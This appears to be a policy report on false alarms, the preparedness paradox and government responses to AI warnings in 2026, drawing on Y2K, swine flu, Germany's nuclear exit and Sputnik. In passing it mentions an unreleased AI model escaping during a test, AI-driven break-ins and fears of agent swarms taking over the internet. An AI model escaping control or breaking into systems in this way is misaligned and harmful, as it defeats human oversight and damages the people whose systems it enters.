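In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second report in 2013, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment, most of them from four publications.

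Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm if regulators took a binding measure against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and only then for individual studies. They classified the cases on their full list as follows.

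| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

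The four false alarms were the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a leaf disease returned as severely as in 1970. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, and regulators in 1977 could not have known that the mechanism probably does not apply to humans. The label was therefore a reasonable precaution given what they knew, even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

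The figure of 28 in the table includes acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics had cited as examples of unfounded fear, so people who collect false alarms can dismiss real dangers.

The count of 4 regulatory false alarms in 88 cases understates how many fears were false. It excludes the MMR scare because no authority restricted the vaccine, but that scare frightened many British parents into refusing vaccination for their children, so it belongs in a debate about public panic. The unsettled cases matter even more. Among only the real risks and the false alarms, one case in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases eventually prove harmless, the share rises to 36 out of 64, or more than half.

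Some of the verdicts are also open to challenge. Cox criticised an earlier publication of the same study in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) for counting highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as true values. The list puts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that US food regulators regard as generally safe, among the real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

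A deeper problem is that the 88 cases are complaints about precautions, not a sample of public fears. The list leaves out precautions that nobody complained about, and fears about other kinds of technology. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" therefore goes beyond their evidence. The review does show that a reputation as a false alarm is unreliable, which is a serious problem for anyone who argues from a list of supposed false alarms.

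Even if most past fears about new technologies had been groundless, that would not justify ignoring a large danger. If nine out of ten had been groundless, the next one would still have a 10 per cent chance of being right, well above the 2 per cent threshold in the earlier example of a suspended model. A critic could fairly reply that 10 per cent is the chance of some harm from a technology, and that any particular disaster is less likely.

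The historical record provides almost no evidence about the risk of human extinction. Every past prediction of extinction has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Precautions can make a warning look like a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Banning nitrites would have increased the risk of botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add an ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its former level, with no loss of protection against botulism. Two critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares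 of recent times".

The preparedness paradox is that a danger averted by preparation looks afterwards as if it had never been real. The best-known example is Y2K, the millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks, power grids and transport systems would fail. The repairs are commonly estimated to have cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, including about $100 billion in the United States.

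The Y2K computer bug caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. It did cause some harmful errors. At a laboratory in Sheffield, for example, a computer miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the power stayed on, and many people decided that the warnings had been a racket. edie reports that the European Environment Agency later suggested examining Y2K as a possible false alarm.

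New Year 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs had worked or had been unnecessary, so judging them requires evidence from places that made fewer repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent far less than the United States and Britain, and they too had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin used this kind of comparison to argue that English-speaking countries had spent too much.

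The comparison is good evidence against the most extreme predictions, but it doesn't show that the bug was harmless. Russia depended less on computers, so failures would have done less damage there. Countries that started late could use software that American companies had already corrected and copy the methods of countries that had started early. Some organisations probably fixed small failures without telling anyone. The lack of reported trouble in Italy is a reason to doubt the value of the last billions that America spent, but a much weaker reason to doubt the value of the first billions, which went to banks and power companies with systems that engineers knew were faulty.

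Similar comparisons will be possible for some harms from AI. In South Korea's autumn cyberattacks, two banks blocked an intruder who stole data from a third. If researchers knew how each bank had prepared, they could begin to estimate how much the preparation helped. But for a worldwide catastrophe, there would be no unprepared country to use as a comparison. If governments control AI strictly for twenty years and nothing terrible happens, some people will say the controls were pointless, and it will be hard to prove them wrong.

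The paradox can also become an excuse, because anybody who wastes money on an imaginary danger can claim to have prevented it. Consultants who sold Y2K repairs had an incentive to say the repairs had prevented a disaster, and companies that sell AI safety services will have the same incentive. Such a claim is credible only if someone can name the faults that the work removed. Y2K engineers could often do this, because they could set a test computer's clock forward and watch the program fail.

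### When the developers give the warning

In most earlier scares, outsiders raised the alarm and the industry offered reassurance. Monks complained about printing, and doctors and parents complained about radio. Makers of hazardous products often knew more than they admitted. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited scientists in advance to cast doubt on any hazard connected with their products, real or not.

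Many of the warnings about AI come from people who build it, including Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction is more than 10 per cent and the July letter on pacing development. This difference from the printing press is important because developers can see unreleased models and failed safety tests, and people seldom exaggerate the faults of their own products.

Experts have worried about their own work before, sometimes with good reason. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard correctly saw that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and he urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. The experiments caused no known disaster, and the US government relaxed its rules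 within a few years. The biologists were probably too worried, although their precautions make it difficult to be sure.

AI developers have a mixed record too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It released the full version nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards. The delay did little harm, but people who remember it have some reason to be sceptical of later warnings.

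A warning can also serve the person who gives it. Garland describes record producers who tried to provoke a moral panic about drugs at raves because it would give their music free publicity. Similarly, a company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Even honest warnings may be biased, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, where they hear the same arguments from one another. The views of a thousand employees are therefore much weaker evidence than those of a thousand people who reached their conclusions independently.

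A warning from developers is stronger evidence of danger the less likely they would be to give it about a safe system. Suppose a listener starts with a 10 per cent estimate that a system is seriously dangerous, and believes developers would warn about a dangerous system nine times out of ten. Their warning should raise the estimate to only about 14 per cent if they would also warn about a safe system six times out of ten, but to 25 per cent if they would do so three times out of ten.

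For this reason, warnings are more convincing when they cost the speaker something. Coxon gave up shares, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, though the restriction also made other companies eager for access. But sincere people can still be wrong, so it is better if outsiders can check the claim. OpenBSD's maintainers could check the flaw Mythos found, but nobody can check Hubinger's 10 per cent figure in the same way.

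## Why governments do too much or too little after a shock

Officials have to respond to warnings like these before anyone can check them. Some spend heavily on a danger that never arrives, and others ignore a real one. Researchers have mostly explained these two errors separately, but a politician can face pressure towards both at the same time.

### What pushes officials to excess

Most public problems take years to get attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents can move a problem to the top of the agenda in a day. These "focusing events", as he calls them, are sudden and fairly rare, and they cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The public hears of them at about the same time as officials do, so officials have no time to prepare a response. Birkland found that such events have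 the most effect when an organised group is ready to use them.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why governments so often respond with an old idea. Civil servants, academics and lobbyists work on favourite proposals for years and wait for a problem to attach them to. A shock or an election opens what Kingdon calls a policy window, which may close within weeks. A government in a hurry takes a proposal that is ready, even if someone designed it for a different problem. Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch" within about a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Axios reported.

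Politicians also fear blame more than they want credit. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that this is because voters punish losses more than they reward gains. In the earlier example, suspending the model was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 2 per cent. Officials who expect to be blamed five times as much for a dollar lost in an attack as for a dollar wasted on a suspension will suspend it whenever that chance is above 0.4 per cent.

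Strong emotion can stop people from considering how likely a harm is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated it in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of losing $20, or of receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock, in an imaginary experiment.

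| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance of harm rose from 1 to 99 per cent, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing $20, but less than 50 per cent more to avoid an electric shock. People who would pay $10 to escape a near-certain shock should pay about 10 cents to escape a 1 per cent chance of one. The choices were hypothetical, and fear may not be the whole explanation. Later work by Peter McGraw and colleagues suggests that people find it easy to multiply $20 by a probability and hard to do the same with anything that has no price. Either explanation would distort decisions about catastrophes, which are both frightening and hard to price. An official who reasons this way will treat a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster much like a 10 per cent chance.

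Overreaction can also spread from one government to another. In 2014 Moshe Maor described "policy bubbles", overreactions that last for years because they keep gaining support. Governments copy one another, much as investors buy a rising share because others are buying it.

### What holds them back

Public attention may not last long enough for a law to pass. Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). For years, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident at first that someone can solve it. Enthusiasm fades as people realise what they would have to give up for a solution, and attention falls, though usually not to its original level. Downs thought the cycle most likely when few people suffer from the problem and many benefit from its causes. The threat of extinction by AI has not yet harmed anyone,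 and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections, and the new Congress does not meet until January, so the alarm must last nearly four months before the newly elected lawmakers can act on it.

Voters give politicians little reason to act early. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. Officials trying to avoid blame can therefore also do too little. In the example, if they count only a tenth of the harm because they expect to leave office before most of it occurs, they will not suspend the model until the chance of an attack exceeds 20 per cent.

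Companies that would bear the cost of a rule have a strong reason to organise against it, while the people it would protect may not know that they need it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. But the industry doesn't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the association had asked him to veto.

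Rivalry between states gives governments a further reason to wait. Each government may prefer that all of them slow down but fear being the only one to do so. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. This is a serious objection to a long American pause, but a much weaker one to requiring companies to report accidents, which would barely slow anyone down.

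Even officials convinced of the danger may not know how to reduce it. A kill switch works only if the developer notices the problem in time and still controls every copy of the model. In July, OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. Tests found a virus resembling the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and it turned out to have infected about 230 soldiers. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people received the vaccine from October, but the epidemic never came. Officials halted the programme on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every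 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 in all.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the next administration's health secretary had commissioned. They describe how doubt disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. The scientists who advised on vaccines privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody asked them for a figure. Ford's health secretary then told the budget office that the virus was expected to kill a million Americans.

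Fear of blame also mattered. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control, argued in a memo that the administration could tolerate wasted money better than needless deaths. White House aides felt cornered, because the memo would probably leak if Ford rejected the advice. In August an unexplained outbreak killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia, and it helped revive a stalled bill that protected the vaccine's makers from lawsuits. Congress passed the bill even though tests had already ruled out swine flu as the cause of the outbreak.

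Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize officials for deciding more than they had to in March. The government needed to order vaccine at once, because making it took months, but it could have decided later whether to inject people. Some scientists wanted to stockpile the vaccine until another outbreak appeared. Sencer replied that influenza could cross the country faster than anyone could vaccinate the population.

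A rough calculation supports the order itself. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. If the chance of another like it was only 2 per cent, and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths, the programme would have saved an average of 700 lives. Congress provided $135 million, so each life saved would have cost about $190,000, which was a reasonable price even in 1976.

By October eight months had passed, including the southern hemisphere's winter, without an outbreak anywhere else. Suppose a pandemic strain would have caused another outbreak by then nine times out of ten. The 2 per cent chance then falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the expected number of lives saved falls to 70. Keeping the vaccine in storage would have preserved part of that benefit without exposing 45 million healthy people to unmeasured side effects. The order in March was therefore sensible, but the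 injections in October look like an overreaction. Someone who had initially put the chance at 20 per cent could still have defended them, since it would have fallen only to about 2.4 per cent. But officials had never agreed on what evidence would make them stop, so the absence of outbreaks after Fort Dix changed very little.

### Germany's nuclear exit

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her government's recent decision to extend the lives of Germany's reactors, and the operators soon shut down the oldest ones. An important state election was less than two weeks away. In June parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short delay during the energy crisis.

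In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the phase-out's cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

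Defenders of the exit answer that it predates Fukushima. A centre-left government had agreed on a phase-out with the industry in 2000, and Merkel had only postponed it in late 2010. They also say that the exit encouraged investment in wind and solar power, and that German electricity from coal more than halved between 2013 and 2023. Coal did fall that much, but it would probably have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running. If the exit sped up renewables, the study overstates the exit's cost, because it compares Germany with a hypothetical Germany that has the same wind and solar power but more reactors.

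The defenders' best argument is that an accident could be very large. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 would have had such an accident about once in 900 years. If it cost €200 billion, the expected loss would be about €0.2 billion a year, far below the €3 billion at the bottom of the economists' range. To reach €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost about €2.7 trillion. A 2011 study by actuaries in Leipzig for the renewable energy industry put the damage from a worst-case accident at about €6 trillion, but neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima came close to that.

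Merkel's government could have compared the deaths from coal and nuclear power in 2011. A 2007 review in *The Lancet* had estimated about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal in Europe, compared with fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. Fukushima gave officials reason to think that even a rich and careful country could lose control of a reactor, but it revealed no new fault in the German ones. Given what officials knew, closing reactors before coal plants was probably an overreaction. Its victims were hard to see because nobody can say which deaths the extra coal caused.

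### Washington after the September alarm

President Trump first responded to the warnings in September 2026 by dismissing them. Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Trump blamed the worry on "negative forces" and then on a "SICK conspiracy". Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) quotes his view that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he doesn't believe either.

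His more serious point was that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration had used such power against Anthropic in June. But when officials use power at their own discretion, after something has gone wrong, companies can't tell from it what they must do beforehand.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told developers to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. WYSO reports that he also told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits. He was right that Altman and Amodei didn't need permission to slow down. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Altman wanted governments to coordinate internationally.

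On 29 September, fifteen days after the "conspiracy" post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It fills one page, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

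- technical controls that monitor what models can do, and stop them from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The first layer addresses what went wrong in July. The third is weaker than it sounds, because the accord does not establish a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then too. The deadlines make it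 easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but the accord still has no penalty for breaking one.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can make companies hand over documents. Its investigation of the industry became public the day after the signing. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency wanted marketing material as well as records of incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing material is relevant because a company that exaggerates its safeguards may have deceived its customers. The investigation had begun in the summer, so the September alarm can't have caused it.

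### Congress and the policy window

Members of Congress reacted within two days of Coxon's resignation. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported, and Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators. As Kingdon would expect, several of the bills they turned to predated the alarm. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a federal framework by early June, and one safety group had already called it too weak. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model.

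The midterm elections changed what the bill's supporters could hope for. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own new requirements in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November Trahan released a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor. Without him, the bill may please more Democrats but be less likely to become law.

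The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Lau and colleagues also report resistance within the party, where incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. A new cross-party House caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. This is useful, but a caucus can't compel anyone to testify.

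Events have also drawn Congress towards a different problem, chip sales to China. Leaders of both parties in the House have supported adding limits on these sales to the annual defence bill. Congress may therefore restrict chip exports before it passes any rule on the safety of American models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names chip exports as the AI issue on which the outgoing Congress might still act.

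### California and the European Union

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits. The state's legislature had finished its session on 31 August, so it did not pass them in response to the resignation. Senate Bill 813 lets the state accredit independent organisations that check AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who audits a system's compliance with state law to register from 2029, and bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work.

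Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm. OpenAI supported both bills. A software trade association opposed them because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom's order of 18 September responded to the alarm more directly. It brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts to consider stronger measures, including inspectors inside AI companies and a kill switch that the government could verify.

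A 2025 California law requires certain developers to publish their safety plans, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Most of the leading American developers are based in the state, so the law partly fills the gap that Congress has left.

The European Union had binding rules before the shocks of 2026, some of them prompted by an earlier shock. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 without specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect their own start-ups. The final law nevertheless requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.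 These duties began in August 2025. From August 2026 the law provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

European officials could therefore use existing powers in September, while Americans were debating whether to create any. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to an unreleased model that escapes during a test. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, but it signed the White House accord a year later. It probably considered the accord less of a burden.

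### Too little, too much or about right

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what such a law should contain. Trump's executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and to propose a definition. The new laws since the alarm came from states and local voters, and include California's audit laws, further worker protections that Newsom signed on 30 September, and the data centre restrictions that towns approved in November.

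Critics who call this too little can point to warnings from both developers and outsiders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is becoming harder to understand. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If compulsory audits cost $500 million a year, they would break even by reducing the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point. Sanders and the campaign group Irreplaceable want much more, a ban on superintelligence and a halt to frontier development, but this calculation doesn't justify either measure.

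People who fear too much regulation mostly worry about future rules, since the accord places little burden on the companies. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued that fear of superintelligence could lead governments to require a licence to train an advanced model, which would hurt small companies and open-source developers. He called the danger from superintelligence hypothetical. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened that premise, because they did not require superintelligence, but licences could still protect large companies from competition. He also worried that distant dangers would distract officials from present harms such as unfair algorithms, but the workers' protections in California suggest that a government can deal with both.

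The case that the response was about right depends on the value of waiting. Auditors and subpoenas produce information, cost little and don't prevent stricter rules later. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start". A law that Congress wrote in a few weeks might have repeated the mistake of 1976, when officials committed to more than they needed to. This is a good argument against an immediate licensing system or a long pause.

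It is a poor argument against making the promised audits compulsory. Six companies have already agreed to hire auditors, so a legal requirement would cost them little extra, and it would also bind any company that broke its promise or never made one. Congress could let a regulator set the testing methods and change them as auditors learn what works. On this point the federal response looks like an underreaction, although three months that included an election is not long for Congress. Waiting also helps only if someone has decided what to wait for. Officials in 1976 had not agreed on what would be a reason to stop, and the accord's signatories have not said which audit finding or incident would be a reason to go further.

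## Treating AI as a security threat

Governments can regulate AI like any other industry, for example with a law on audits. They can also treat it as a threat to the nation's survival, and people may then accept secrecy, seizures and unexplained orders that they would otherwise reject. Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that others accept exceptional measures.

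### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the fullest account of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker, usually a political leader, names something that has to survive, such as a state, a currency or a national culture, and claims that its existence is in urgent danger. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can break rules that would normally apply, for example by censoring newspapers or detaining people without trial. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors in which the three writers thought this process could happen: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

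Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* describes the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, like a promise or a bet. A minister who calls migration a security problem claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver distrusts such claims because "power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue.

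He would rather return most issues to ordinary politics, a move he calls desecuritisation. Officials give up their exceptional powers, and critics can argue about costs without seeming to endanger the country. This can happen even if the danger remains. Road accidents, for example, kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and the country deals with them through speed limits, insurance and vehicle standards.

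Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 was a securitising move on behalf of humanity. He held no office, and only part of his audience believed him. President Trump rejected the claim outright, and Congress granted no emergency powers in response.

### Objections to the theory

The theory is vague about who the audience is and what counts as acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, cites Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament but failed to win over the public, so whether "the audience" accepted his claim depends on which of the two it refers to. Some researchers treat a change of policy as a sign of acceptance, which is circular if they also use acceptance to explain the change.

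Securitisation theory gives no way to tell whether a threat is real. A leader who warns of an approaching army and a leader who invents one go through the same steps. The theory's founders left this question out deliberately because they wanted to explain how such claims succeed. Showing that officials have securitised AI therefore doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that securitization theory concentrates on what leaders say at one moment. Images and bureaucratic routines can also turn something into a security matter, sometimes over years. The review cites waiting zones inside airports, which governments have created through ordinary laws. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits this objection well. Officials relied on existing export law and, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics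 in their letter, so any persuasion that was needed happened inside the government.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The American reaction to Sputnik shows what securitisation can cost and what lasting effects it can have. In November 1957, a month after the launch, the Gaither committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground by 1959. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending on weapons and shelters over five years, a total roughly equal to one year's defence budget.

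In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These figures were based on what Soviet industry could build, but they were easy to mistake for a forecast of what it would build. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Senators and newspaper columnists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

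Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found little sign of missiles ready for use, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. He held the highest office and had some of the best information, yet his attempt to calm the country failed. His failure counts against Wæver's remark that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, because in this case the elites disagreed and the more frightening claim prevailed.

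Satellite photographs settled the question. On 21 September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers that could hit the United States, and forecast no large increase in the coming months. The 1958 estimate had said there could be 20 to 50 times as many by about that date. Later evidence suggests that the true number was about four. The United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles, as well as others on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

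Kennedy had sped up missile production before the new estimate arrived, and he did not reverse that decision afterwards. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his weakness. The false gap doesn't explain the whole build-up, because the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got and the Soviet Union might have built quickly later, as it did. Still, officials who ordered missiles in 1958 had a better excuse than those who kept ordering them on a similar scale after September 1961.

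The reaction to Sputnik also brought large gains. In 1958 the government founded NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year. The National Defense Education Act provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal education funding had been asking for it for years, and Sputnik gave them their opportunity. Congress also made borrowers sign a statement that they did not support overthrowing the government, but repealed this requirement in 1962.

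None of these gains depended on the number of Soviet missiles. Better physics teaching would have been worthwhile even if the Soviet Union had built none, whereas the 900th Minuteman missile was hard to justify without a large enemy force. Some spending on AI security is like the physics teaching, such as repairing old software in hospitals and power companies, which is useful even if no swarm of AI agents ever attacks them.

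### Control or haste

Security arguments can be used to justify either restraining AI companies or speeding them up, depending on whether the threat is seen as the AI system itself or another country's AI. The US government acted on the first view when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. House Speaker Mike Johnson took the second in September, when he warned against losing a race to China.

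*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of arguments for developing AI quickly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting policy, in which states give up safety rules to win the race. If every state does this, all of them face the dangers that the rules would have reduced.

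He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and winning the race makes the country safer. He disputes each assumption. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what they are liable for. And a country that removes safeguards may help its enemies, who can use the same models for propaganda or to design a biological weapon.

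The figures on the gap between American and Chinese models are now old. In September 2026, the top American model scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best openly released model. The index differs from the measure Abiri used, and China may have stronger closed models, but the comparison suggests the gap had not kept closing.

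A small gap could also support the other side. A country with a year's lead can spend a month on safety tests and keep most of its lead, but a country with a month's lead would lose all of it. Abiri would have to answer that such a short lead is worth little anyway. That is convincing for a commercial chatbot, which a rival will soon match, but less so for a system that can find flaws in an enemy's networks, where a few weeks might matter a great deal. His point about the burden of rules is stronger, because the choice is rarely between full regulation and none, and light rules such as accident reporting take little time.

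*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and some safety groups use talk of an arms race and of extinction to justify lower safety standards for military AI. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people.

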